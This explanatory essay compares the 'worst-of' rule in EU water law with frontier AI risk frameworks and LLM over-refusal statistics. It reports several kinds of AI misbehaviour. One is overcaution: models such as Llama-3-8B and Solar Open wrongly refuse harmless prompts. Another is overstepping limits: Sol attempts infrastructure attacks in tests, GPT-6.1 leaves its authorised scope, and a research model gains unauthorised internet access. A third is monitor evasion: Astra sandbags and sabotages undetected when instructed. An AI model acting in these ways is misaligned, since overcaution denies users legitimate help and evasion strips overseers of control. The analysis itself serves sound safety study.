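Airavata is worse than Qwen on both measures, so its developers could reduce both errors before they had to choose between them. Sensitive words seem to trigger many of the wrongful refusals. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

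However, Qwen's excellent result depends heavily on the prompts. In the *OPIUM* experiment, the same model answered 32.5% of the harmful prompts, about 200 times the rate that Al Hasan and Biswas measured. A buyer who saw only their figures could conclude that the conflict between limits doesn't affect Qwen.

These are also small models released by early 2025. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) included larger models, such as Claude and GPT models, in tests on national security and public safety in English and Korean. No model had both a harmful-compliance score under 15% and an over-refusal rate under 2%. The Claude and GPT models had low harmful compliance but varied more in how often they refused harmless prompts. Solar Open, a Korean model, also had low harmful compliance but refused about 19% of harmless prompts, the highest rate of any model.

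One way to compare methods without weighing wrongful refusals against harmful compliance is to cap one and minimise the other. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) treats any method that makes a model refuse more than 10% of harmless prompts as unfit for deployment, and compares the remaining methods by how many harmful prompts they make it refuse. This approach accepts whatever harmful compliance is left, which may suit a general chatbot whose worst answers do limited damage. For a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, a developer would have more reason to cap harmful compliance first and then reduce wrongful refusals as far as that cap allows.

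## How the worst-of rule has worked in European water law

The European Union has used the worst-of rule to grade its waters for about 25 years. The rule comes from *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), known as the Water Framework Directive. The directive gave member states until the end of 2015 to bring their rivers, lakes, coastal waters and groundwater to "good" status, with extensions that mostly run out in 2027. More than half of Europe's surface waters still miss that standard, and some river basin managers say the rule makes their work look like a failure.

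### How the worst element sets the grade

Regulators first divide the water into *water bodies*, such as a lake or a stretch of river. They then give each surface water body two ratings. Its *ecological status* is high, good, moderate, poor or bad, and its *chemical status* is either good or not good.

Ecological status depends on several *quality elements*. The biological ones are algae, larger plants, invertebrates and fish. The others include oxygen, nutrients, and the river's shape and flow.

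To grade a biological element, biologists compare what lives in the water with what they would expect to find if people had barely disturbed it. The result is a ratio between 0 and 1. Suppose a country puts its class boundaries at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and a river scores 0.85 for algae, 0.70 for plants, 0.65 for invertebrates and 0.35 for fish. The average, 0.64, would make the river "good", but under the directive it is "poor" because its lowest score, for fish, falls in that class.

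Elements differ in how far they can lower a river's grade. A biological element can lower it to any class, but oxygen and nutrients can lower it only as far as "moderate", and physical shape can only stop it from being "high". Beyond that, a weir lowers the grade mainly by blocking fish.

The directive repeats the worst-of rule at other levels. A water body fails chemical status if a single substance exceeds its standard. The overall status of a surface water body is the poorer of its ecological and chemical status, and the overall status of groundwater is the poorer of its chemical and quantitative status. If two objectives cover the same water body, the stricter one applies.

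### From a grade to a limit on permits

When the worst element sets the grade and a river is "poor" because of its fish, somebody could damage its algae, plants and invertebrates without changing the grade. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this problem in *Bund für Umwelt und Naturschutz Deutschland eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, a 2015 case about dredging the river Weser in northern Germany.

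In 2011, a German waterways authority approved three projects to deepen the river for larger ships. One would lower the channel between the open sea and Bremerhaven by up to 1.16 metres, so that large container ships could reach the port at any tide. Currents would speed up, salt water would move further upstream and more silt would settle outside the channel. The authority accepted that some water bodies would get worse, but it expected them to stay in the same class, so it concluded that the change was not a "deterioration". An environmental group, BUND, challenged the approval.

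The directive required countries to prevent deterioration but did not define it. The term could be read to mean only a fall in the class of the whole water body, or any harmful change. The court adopted an intermediate position proposed by the European Commission, under which deterioration occurs as soon as one quality element falls by one class, even if the water body's overall class stays the same. If an element is already in the lowest class, any further decline in that element counts as deterioration.

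The table applies this to the river with the poor fish.

| Effect of a project | River's class afterwards | Deterioration if only the river's class counts? | Deterioration under the 2015 judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertebrates fall from 0.65 to 0.55 | Poor | No | Yes |
| Algae fall from 0.85 to 0.45 | Poor | No | Yes |
| Fish fall from 0.35 to 0.25 | Poor | No | No |
| Fish fall from 0.35 to 0.15 | Bad | Yes | Yes |
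| Fish already at 0.15 fall to 0.14 | Bad | No | Yes |

The judges gave two reasons, both of which follow from the worst-of rule. If only the overall class counted, countries would have no legal reason to protect any element except the worst, and waters already in the lowest class would lose all protection because they have no lower class to fall into.

The compromise has an odd result at the bottom of the scale. The fish score can fall from 0.39 to 0.21 without legally counting as deterioration, while a fall from 0.19 to 0.18 does count. The court accepted wide classes higher up the scale but wanted the most damaged waters to get particular attention.

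Germany argued that only "serious impairment" should count, which would have meant weighing the damage against the economic benefits. The CJEU replied that such weighing belongs in the directive's exemptions, not in the definition of deterioration.

The judgment also settled that the duty applies to individual projects, not only to long-term plans. Unless an exemption applies, a country must refuse a permit for a project that may cause deterioration or jeopardise the achievement of good status by the deadline. In 2016, Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled the Weser approval unlawful.

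The judgment sets a separate limit for each element, at the bottom of that element's current class. In the example, the algae must stay above 0.8, while the fish may fall to 0.2. A new project may therefore be limited by an element other than the one that sets the river's grade. A port that harms algae but not fish must stay within the algae limit, whatever the condition of the fish.

### One pollutant in groundwater

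A later case extended the same approach to groundwater. In September 2016, authorities in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia approved a motorway project that would drain rainwater from the road into the ground and nearby waters, according to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2020.5* (2020). Landowners who drew water from private wells objected.

In 2018, Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether groundwater counts as deteriorating as soon as a project pushes one pollutant over its standard (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Press release no. 26/2018 of 26 April 2018*). The Court of Justice ruled in May 2020 that it does (case C-535/18). If a pollutant is already over its standard, any foreseeable increase in its concentration also counts as deterioration. Regulators have to consider each monitoring point separately, so clean water at one well can't make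 up for polluted water at another.

This is stricter than the Californian practice of declaring an undesirable result only when several wells cross their thresholds. The court also confirmed that people "directly concerned" by a breach can challenge it in court. ClientEarth's *Court of Justice ensures standing for individuals to challenge breaches* (2020) treats this as the most notable part of the judgment.

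### Making "good" mean the same across borders

Each country uses its own methods to score algae or fish, so a country could reach good status by setting a lower boundary for it. To prevent this, the directive requires *intercalibration*, in which countries with similar waters, such as Alpine lakes, compare how their methods classify those waters and adjust boundaries that differ too much from the others.

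Suppose the countries in a group translate their methods to a common scale on which each class is 0.2 wide, and their average boundary between "good" and "moderate" is 0.60. EU guidance generally allows a difference of up to a quarter of a class, or 0.05 here. A country whose boundary corresponds to 0.52 has to raise it, but one at 0.68 may keep its boundary because countries are allowed to be stricter. The Commission then writes the results into law, most recently in a decision of February 2024, available on EUR-Lex.

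Intercalibration covers only the two boundaries that separate "high", "good" and "moderate", as the court noted in its 2015 Weser judgment. Those two boundaries are enough to decide whether a river passes. Countries have more freedom in setting the boundaries between "moderate", "poor" and "bad", although under the same judgment a fall across one of these can also block a permit.

The exercise also compares fish only with fish and algae only with algae, so it doesn't test whether "good" means the same level of health for both. The worst-of rule requires this equivalence, for which the directive relies on verbal definitions. "Good" means that an element departs only slightly from undisturbed conditions, and biologists have to decide what "slightly" means for each group of organisms.

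### Countries that measure less can look better

Not all countries have followed the rule when grading their waters. In the second set of six-year plans, the status countries reported matched the worst-of rule for 87% of classified rivers and 76% of lakes, according to *Comparison of ecological status between countries and river basin management plans* (Lyche Solheim, Austnes and colleagues, 2020), written for the European Topic Centre that supports the European Environment Agency on water.

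The exceptions can greatly change a country's results. Finland reported that 64% of its rivers were in good or high status, but applying the rule to its own data gives 45%. A neighbour with identical rivers that followed the rule would report a figure 19 percentage points lower and appear to have done worse.

A country can follow the rule exactly and still report more of its rivers as good by measuring fewer elements. Suppose each of four elements has an 80% chance of being good in any river, independently of the others. A country that monitors one element will report 80% of its rivers as good, and a country that monitors all four will report 41%. In real rivers the elements tend to decline together, which narrows this gap but never reverses it.

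A regulator who starts monitoring fish can lower her country's results without any change in the water, and she may then have to pay for repairs. The worst-of rule can therefore discourage monitoring as well as make comparisons between countries unfair. The duty to monitor weakens this disincentive, but Lyche Solheim and colleagues found major differences in which elements countries used and how they combined them. They concluded that the results for single biological elements are the best basis for comparing countries and showing progress. Overall status covers more water bodies but is harder to compare.

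### Does the rule hide progress?

Some of the people who are supposed to carry out the rule have objected to it. At a conference in Lahti, Finland, in June 2019, an association of European river-basin organisations called for its revision because of its "demobilizing effect", according to Water News Europe's *European river basin organisations plea for revision ‘One out all out’ principle* (2019). In the draft declaration, the association argued that the grades don't reflect partial progress, especially when managers have reduced the main pressures on a river.

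Suppose a city spends ten years improving its sewage treatment. Nutrients fall and the algae recover from "poor" to "good", but an old weir still keeps the fish in "poor". The river's grade is therefore still "poor", and the mayor has little to show voters for the money. Similarly, a river with three "moderate" elements cannot become "good" until all three improve.

If the rule were hiding widespread progress, the results for single elements should show it. The Topic Centre's study compared those results between the first and second planning cycles and found that 21% had improved and 20% had declined. On these figures, the overall grades had hardly risen mainly because the waters themselves had barely improved.

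The evidence counts against the idea that a different rule would have revealed a general recovery, but it has limits. Part of the 41% that changed may reflect new methods or measurement error. Classes are also wide, so a river whose algae score rose from 0.42 to 0.58 would show no change on either measure. And a European total can hide individual basins where the managers' complaint is justified.

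According to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/805 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission's 2019 fitness check of its water laws found them broadly fit for purpose. The check attributed the slow progress to slow implementation, partly for lack of money, and to other policies that took too little account of water. Living Rivers Europe, a coalition of environmental groups, similarly argues in *Water Framework Directive review and revision* (2026) that the objectives remain unmet because countries haven't done enough. It estimates that spending on existing water law falls short by about €23 billion a year.

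These replies are a stronger case for the standard than for the way officials report results. If the fish can't get past the weir, the river should fail, and an average that passed it would misinform the public. But under the worst-of rule, a regulator can still publish the algae's recovery next to the river's "poor" grade. The river-basin organisations also recommended that reports include more indicators of positive trends.

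### The mercury problem

The worst-of rule has hidden the most information in assessments of chemical status. Mercury from burning coal and other sources has settled on land and water across Europe for generations and builds up in fish. Some flame retardants are also widespread and break down slowly. A water body fails if even one substance exceeds its standard, so these pollutants determine the result for most of Europe's surface waters.

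The European Environment Agency's 2024 report on the state of water found that 29% of surface water bodies were in good chemical status in 2021. Leaving out mercury and the other widespread, persistent substances raises the figure to about 80%. The share in good or high ecological status was 37%.

The recitals of the 2026 directive cite the same report but give the shares from the agency's previous report, from 2018, which were 38% for chemical status and 40% for ecological status. Living Rivers Europe says that less than 30% of surface waters meet EU standards, which is consistent with the lower figure. Comparisons over time are also difficult because some countries reported late. According to a European Commission staff document, only 20 member states filed their third set of river-basin plans in time for the Commission's latest assessment.

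The waters that make up the difference between 29% and 80% are still contaminated with mercury, and the standard exists mainly to protect birds and mammals that eat fish. But the failing grade is almost no help to a river manager deciding what to do. She can make a factory stop discharging cadmium, but she can't stop mercury from falling out of the air or remove what is already in the mud. In Sweden, every surface water body fails on chemical status, so a remote mountain lake gets the same grade as a harbour full of industrial waste.

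The mercury standard is far below the EU's limits for mercury in fish sold as food, so a lake can fail even if its fish are legal to sell. The lower limit can be justified because an otter eats much more fish for its weight than most people do. Even so, a failure on mercury can represent a quite different amount of harm from a failure on another substance.

Since 2013, EU law has let countries publish separate maps for the widespread persistent substances. A lake with too much mercury still fails, but people can see whether it would pass without these substances. Publishing both results keeps the standard and restores most of the information that the single grade removes. Dropping mercury from the grade altogether would give governments less reason to reduce emissions from power stations.

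### Where the directive allows a trade

The directive offsets its strict grading with broad exemptions. According to the 2019 fitness check, more than half of all European water bodies had at least one exemption.

Some exemptions give countries more time to reach good status, and others let them set lower targets where this would be infeasible or disproportionately expensive. Countries can also designate a river as "heavily modified" if restoring its natural shape would seriously harm uses such as navigation or flood protection. The river then has to reach good ecological *potential*, a standard that allows for physical changes such as a dam or a deepened channel. Another exemption covers temporary deterioration caused by exceptional events, such as extreme floods.

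For new projects, the most important exemption is Article 4(7). It lets a country approve a change to the physical shape of a river, or to the level of groundwater, even if a quality element falls by a class. The country has to meet four conditions:

- It takes all practicable steps to limit the damage.
- It explains its reasons in the river-basin plan.
- The project is of overriding public interest, or its benefits to health, safety or sustainable development outweigh the benefits of protecting the water.
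- No significantly better environmental option could achieve the same benefits at a reasonable cost.

Article 4(7) of the Water Framework Directive lets a government weigh the benefits of a port against the harm to a fish population. An averaging rule would make that trade-off automatically, using weights set years earlier for every river. Under Article 4(7), the government has to justify the specific project on the specific river, and opponents can challenge it in court. This procedure is slower, and a government that badly wants a project may find an overriding public interest in it. But the damage is still recorded as a deterioration that the government chose to accept.

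The exemption is narrower for pollution. A project that discharges pollutants without physically altering the river can't use the main part of Article 4(7). It can use the provision for "sustainable human development activities", but that covers only a fall from high to good status. A new factory whose wastewater would push invertebrates from "good" to "moderate" therefore has to clean up its discharge or be built elsewhere.

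### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the directive in 2026 for the first time since the Weser judgment. EUR-Lex says the changes took effect on 10 May, while WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported their entry into force on 11 May. Member states have until 22 December 2027 to put them into national law.

The amendment keeps the worst-of rule for overall status, which is still the poorer of ecological and chemical status. It also writes the court's definition of deterioration into the law almost word for word. A fall of one class in one element counts as deterioration "even if that lowering does not result in a fall" in the water body's overall class. A future court could have reinterpreted the old text, but now only the legislature can change the definition.

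Two new exemptions make that definition less strict in practice. Under Article 4(7a), a project may cause short-term damage if nobody can detect it after one year, or after three years for biological elements. WAM gives the rebuilding of a bridge as an example. The authority has to assess the damage reliably beforehand and check afterwards that it has gone, and the exemption doesn't cover damage from direct discharges of pollutants. The change responds to a 2022 ruling in a French case, in which the Court of Justice held that even brief deterioration counts. Under that ruling, a few months of muddy water could require the full Article 4(7) procedure.

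Article 4(7b) is a new exemption for projects that move polluted water or sediment without adding to the total pollution, such as dredging a harbour. Chemical status has only two classes, so a water body that fails is already in the lowest one, where any further decline counts as deterioration. Because mercury is almost everywhere, this could block a great deal of dredging. The exemption applies only if the receiving water already fails for most of the relocated pollutants and the move is not expected to lower its ecological class. The move must also not increase the overall risk to people or the environment, or make drinking water harder to purify.

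This is defensible because moving contaminated mud between two contaminated stretches of river may do little extra harm. But it weakens the court's protection of the worst waters, since a stretch that fails for most of the pollutants in the mud can now receive more of them and more of some others.

The amendment also moves pollutants of national or regional concern from ecological status to chemical status. A water body that exceeds the limit for one of them still fails overall, but the failure now counts under chemical status. Ecological results may therefore improve and chemical results get worse with no change in the water.

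Some waters that now pass will also fail because the EU has added bisphenol A, several pharmaceuticals and a combined standard for 25 PFAS to the list of substances for surface waters. The PFAS standard is itself a sum, like the effective dose in radiation protection.

The legislature also gave the river-basin organisations part of what they had asked for. The Commission may now adopt indicators of progress that allow comparisons between countries, and countries must publish their biological monitoring data every three years and their chemical data every two. A city that has restored the algae in its river will be able to show the improvement with official figures, even if the river is still rated "poor".

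### The dispute over a further revision

In December 2025, before the amendment took effect, the Commission said it would review the Water Framework Directive and revise it again in the second quarter of 2026, with particular attention to simplification and "potential bottlenecks". This was part of a plan to improve access to critical raw materials.

Living Rivers Europe regards this as a concession to the mining industry. The coalition argues that Article 4(7) is already flexible enough, that the Commission has shown no evidence that a revision would save companies much money, and that reopening the law would disrupt preparations for the next river-basin plans, for 2028 to 2033. It also fears that a narrow proposal could grow during negotiations, as the previous amendment did when governments added exemptions to it.

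The industry does face a real difficulty, though, because a lithium or copper mine has to be where the ore is and can't move to a less sensitive river. If its wastewater would lower one quality element by one class, the main exemption doesn't apply, however strong the public interest in the metal. The coalition answers that mines can treat their water, and cites investments at the Kittilä gold mine in Finnish Lapland. A decision on a new exemption would need evidence of how much treatment would cost at other mines and whether any would still breach the limit.

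The Commission did not mention the worst-of rule in the aims it announced. It could meet those aims by extending Article 4(7) to certain discharges, or by raising the threshold at which damage counts as deterioration. Neither change would affect how rivers are graded. A river whose fish are rated "poor" would still be rated "poor" overall, but a mine upstream might get a permit to harm its invertebrates as well.

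## Setting limits across risk domains for frontier AI models

Tests of a new AI model may show that it is excellent at hacking, fairly good at teaching biology and mediocre at research. The developer has to combine these results into one decision about whether to keep training the model and another about whether to release it. The leading developers have published policies for doing this. OpenAI's policy began in 2023 with a simple rule that the model's worst rating in any risk domain determined the decision, but the company has since replaced this with a more flexible approach.

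### One score for four domains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four risk domains: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. OpenAI scored a model's risk in each domain as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. The domain with the highest risk determined whether OpenAI could deploy the model or develop it further.

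| Worst score | Consequence |
|---|---|
| High or critical without safeguards | Stronger security, so that nobody can steal the model |
| High with safeguards | No release, but development may continue |
| Critical with safeguards | No release, and no further development except to make the model safer |

OpenAI (2023) said it wanted its commitments to apply when risk rose in any one domain, rather than only when it rose in all of them, because a model's abilities improve at different rates. It also hoped that separate scores would let it aim safeguards at one domain and need broad, disruptive measures less often.

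In its system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, OpenAI scored CBRN, persuasion and autonomy as medium and cybersecurity as low. The overall score was medium, so OpenAI could release the model. This fits the worst-of rule, but taking the most common score would give the same result. GPT-4o, from 2024, is a clearer case. Its overall score was also medium, although OpenAI scored it medium only for persuasion and low in the other three domains.

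OpenAI's rule treated a given score as equally serious in every domain. A model was "high" for persuasion if it could match somebody capable of swaying a whole country, and "high" for CBRN if it could help a person with basic training make a weapon. Either rating was enough to block a release. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and gave no argument that these two were equally bad.

### Matching safeguards to each domain

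The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the overall score and the low and medium levels. Each domain now has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Each threshold has its own list of required safeguards.

| Domain | A model is High if it can | What High requires |
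|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Help people with basic training create known threats | Stronger security; safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company |
| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would | Stronger security |

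At Critical, the rule is the same in all three domains: OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The 2023 version made it hard to release a model that was dangerous in any domain. The 2025 version allows the release of a dangerous model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A single domain can still stop a release, because good safeguards in cybersecurity don't make up for inadequate ones in biology. But the developer has more ways to reduce the risk, such as making the model refuse more requests, monitoring users or limiting some functions to people it trusts. It has to withhold the whole model only if none of these is enough.

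OpenAI also changed how it tests safeguards. In 2023 it planned to repeat the capability tests on the safeguarded model and see whether the score fell. It now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every question in a biology test gets a low score, but a determined user might still get answers by rephrasing the questions. The 2025 version requires evidence about each safeguard, such as how often expert attackers get past it.

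OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the policy too vague about the level of assurance to be much of a commitment. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group, although the board can reverse it. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, outsiders can check whether OpenAI followed the procedure but not whether it set its limits correctly.

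The same review objected that only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, which is true of the main thresholds. But OpenAI also says it may require a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions) if the model can carry out long attacks unaided and is High or Critical in *any* domain.

### A common severity level

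The 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a domain only if it could plausibly cause harm on that scale. It stopped tracking persuasion because it decided that persuasion's risks didn't fit the definition, and it moved them to other policies.

This definition equates casualties with money, but only roughly and at one level of harm. If "thousands" means 5,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $500 billion, one casualty counts as much as $100 million. OpenAI doesn't use this figure to price casualties or claim that 50 casualties are equivalent to $5 billion. It uses the equivalence only to decide which domains deserve the strictest process.

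OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet new AI laws, sets a much lower bar. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which equates one death with $20 million of damage. OpenAI uses both documents, so a cyberattack that cost $20 billion would count as severe under the newer one but not the older one.

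Risk also depends on probability, not just severity. Disasters in two domains could each kill thousands of people, but one could be a hundred times as likely as the other. "High" for biology and "High" for cybersecurity describe what a model can do without giving a probability of harm, so a common severity level doesn't make the thresholds equally strict.

OpenAI's newer document comes closer to covering both halves. In it, OpenAI states that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of human control over a model, and that it won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but it gives no figure for that level. OpenAI also brings back persuasion, under the name "harmful manipulation", but sets no risk tiers for it because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

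### When a competitor is less careful

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards in a risk domain if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that domain without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

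The argument for this clause is that a safeguard achieves little if the same help is available elsewhere. If anyone can get bomb-making advice from one model, a second model's refusals mostly affect people with legitimate questions, such as chemistry students. The argument against it is that the least careful developer can influence everyone else's limits. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 50%. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor would still let OpenAI drop to 51%. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent that, and a company losing customers to the competitor is badly placed to make that judgement.

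European water law takes the opposite approach to its worst rivers, where one polluter can't use another's pollution as an excuse.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind handle one bad domain

Anthropic's 2025 policy also matched safeguards to capability thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN threshold, so it added stronger security and filters aimed narrowly at CBRN weapons. Concern about this one domain led to added safeguards without stopping the release or affecting most users. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place, the policy called for interim measures and, as a last resort, withdrawing the model or pausing training.

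The third version, from February 2026, weakened that last resort. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Risk in a single domain can therefore require more work on safeguards, but whether it can stop development depends partly on what other companies are doing. OpenAI's competitor clause similarly makes the level of safeguards depend partly on other companies.

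Google DeepMind (2025) organises its framework around "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before releasing it externally. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use. The company also explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

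All three companies can therefore add safeguards for one domain without affecting the others, and none of them averages risk across domains. They differ more in what happens if the safeguards aren't ready.

### GPT-6 Astra and the cyber limit

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached that threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

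A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

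OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI released the model two days later, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cybersecurity functions.

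OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra High for biological and chemical weapons, based on several tests, and below High for self-improvement. Biological risk probably didn't delay the release, because OpenAI concluded that it could keep the existing High safeguards. Cybersecurity was the binding limit. It slowed training and determined which functions most customers could use.

Under the 2023 framework, Astra would have scored critical overall before safeguards. OpenAI could still have released it if safeguards had brought the score down to medium. The company had suggested that restricting a model to trusted users might count as a safeguard. The main difference in 2026 is that OpenAI restricted certain functions instead of the whole model.

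The cyber limit also affects customers who never wanted a hacking tool, because one function could not be entirely separated from the rest. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It also estimated that its new monitoring of training and tests used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

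Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test using *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the remaining 8.5%. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their task, Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but if there were 100 tests, for example, seeing no attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

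The procedure is easier to criticise. The 2025 framework required a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that point. On 18 August it was still promising to do so. In its announcements, OpenAI described many of the controls it had applied to Astra, but it gave no general standard that others could use to judge them. OpenAI wrote the limit while it was deciding whether the model met it, much as the agencies at Tulare Lake set thresholds at the levels they expected their own projects to achieve.

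### A release stopped by alignment

OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of a different limit. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later cited it as an example of a model that was held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

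The three risk domains cover what a model can do, so none of them measures GPT-6.1's failure, which was in how it tended to behave. The 2025 framework mostly treats alignment as one of the safeguards. If alignment gets worse, the risk rises in every domain where the model could cause harm by itself, even if no capability score changes. A developer that looked only at its capability thresholds could miss this increase.

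In September, an unreleased OpenAI research model also gained limited internet access during training by exploiting a mistake in the network's configuration. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It paused all of this work because the failure was in the containment that all its tests relied on.

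OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, along with two new models. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons, according to the blogger thezvi, who quotes the ratings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra was also rated High for self-improvement, and was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had released outside the company. OpenAI increased its monitoring and checked alignment. But under the 2025 framework, a High rating for self-improvement requires only stronger security, so a third serious rating didn't have to stop the release.

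Anthropic faced an easier decision that autumn. It judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had crossed its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the second, which concerns novel weapons. A model that has just crossed the first threshold falls in the same band as one that has almost reached the second, although the latter model could be far more dangerous. The wide classes in European water law have the same weakness.

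### Can each domain be judged alone?

Assessing each domain separately is practical because a virologist can design the biology tests and a hacker the cybersecurity tests, and neither has to know how to weigh a pandemic against a power cut. But OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its domains were "likely to interact", and there are at least three ways a model could stay within every domain's limit and still be too dangerous.

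The first is a combination of abilities. Suppose terrorists have to break into a laboratory's computers and then grow the pathogen described in the stolen files. Without a model, they have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, or 1% overall. A model that raises both chances to 30% raises the overall chance to 9%. If the developer's limit in each domain is a fourfold increase, the model stays within both limits because it only triples the chance of success at each step, even though it makes the whole plot nine times as likely to succeed.

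The developer can deal with this by treating the plot as a separate indicator and testing it from start to finish. Four domains can combine in 11 ways, so testing every combination would take a lot of work. In practice, the developer would have to pick the combinations that an attacker might plausibly use.

Cybersecurity deserves special attention because a model's cyber capabilities can undermine the assessment of all the other domains. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model able to act alone for long periods and get around sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. The events of July and September 2026 made this less hypothetical. A developer should therefore confirm that its containment holds before relying on a reassuring result in biology.

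Shared safeguards are another link between domains. Suppose three domains each have their own monitoring system, and each system independently has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one domain loses its protection is 27%, but the chance that all three do is only 0.1%. If the domains instead share one monitor with the same 10% failure rate, the chance that any domain loses protection falls to 10%, but the chance that all three do rises to 10%. The average number of unprotected domains is the same in both cases, so assessing each domain separately doesn't reveal the greater risk of losing all three protections at once.

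Astra's monitors cover more than one domain. They check its actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI noted that these findings came mainly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, a weaker monitor is a reason to re-examine the safeguards in every domain that depends on it.

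Sharing safeguards across domains can also help, since those OpenAI added for cybersecurity may catch dangerous behaviour in biology. thezvi doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved a Critical rating for biology but wasn't confident, and wrote that he would have worried more if they had not already been rated Critical for cybersecurity. That is reasonable for safeguards that cover all uses of a model, such as encryption of its stored files, but not for a filter trained to recognise hacking, which would not catch misuse involving biological viruses.

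The last problem is that moderate risks add up. Suppose each domain's limit allows a 0.1% chance of a severe event per year. With three domains, the total is about 0.3%. If five developers' models each carry that risk for ten years, the chance of at least one severe event is about 14%, even though no model exceeded a limit. Similarly, a chemical mixture can fail a hazard index even when each chemical is below its own limit.

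A common severity level lets the developer add these probabilities, because it can count severe events whatever their cause. But the level is only a minimum, so the count treats every event above it the same. OpenAI thinks a new pathogen could cause millions of deaths, and that would count as one event, as would an attack that killed 5,000 people. A 0.01% chance of five million deaths means 500 expected deaths, while a 0.1% chance of 5,000 deaths means five. Adding the probabilities would give the second risk ten times the weight of the first, although it has a hundredth of the expected deaths.

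### A limit on the total risk

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers state directly how much risk is too much. A *risk threshold* combines a severity and a probability. For example, it might specify how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. Capability thresholds such as High and Critical are indirect, because using them means assuming that a model with the capability poses too much risk.

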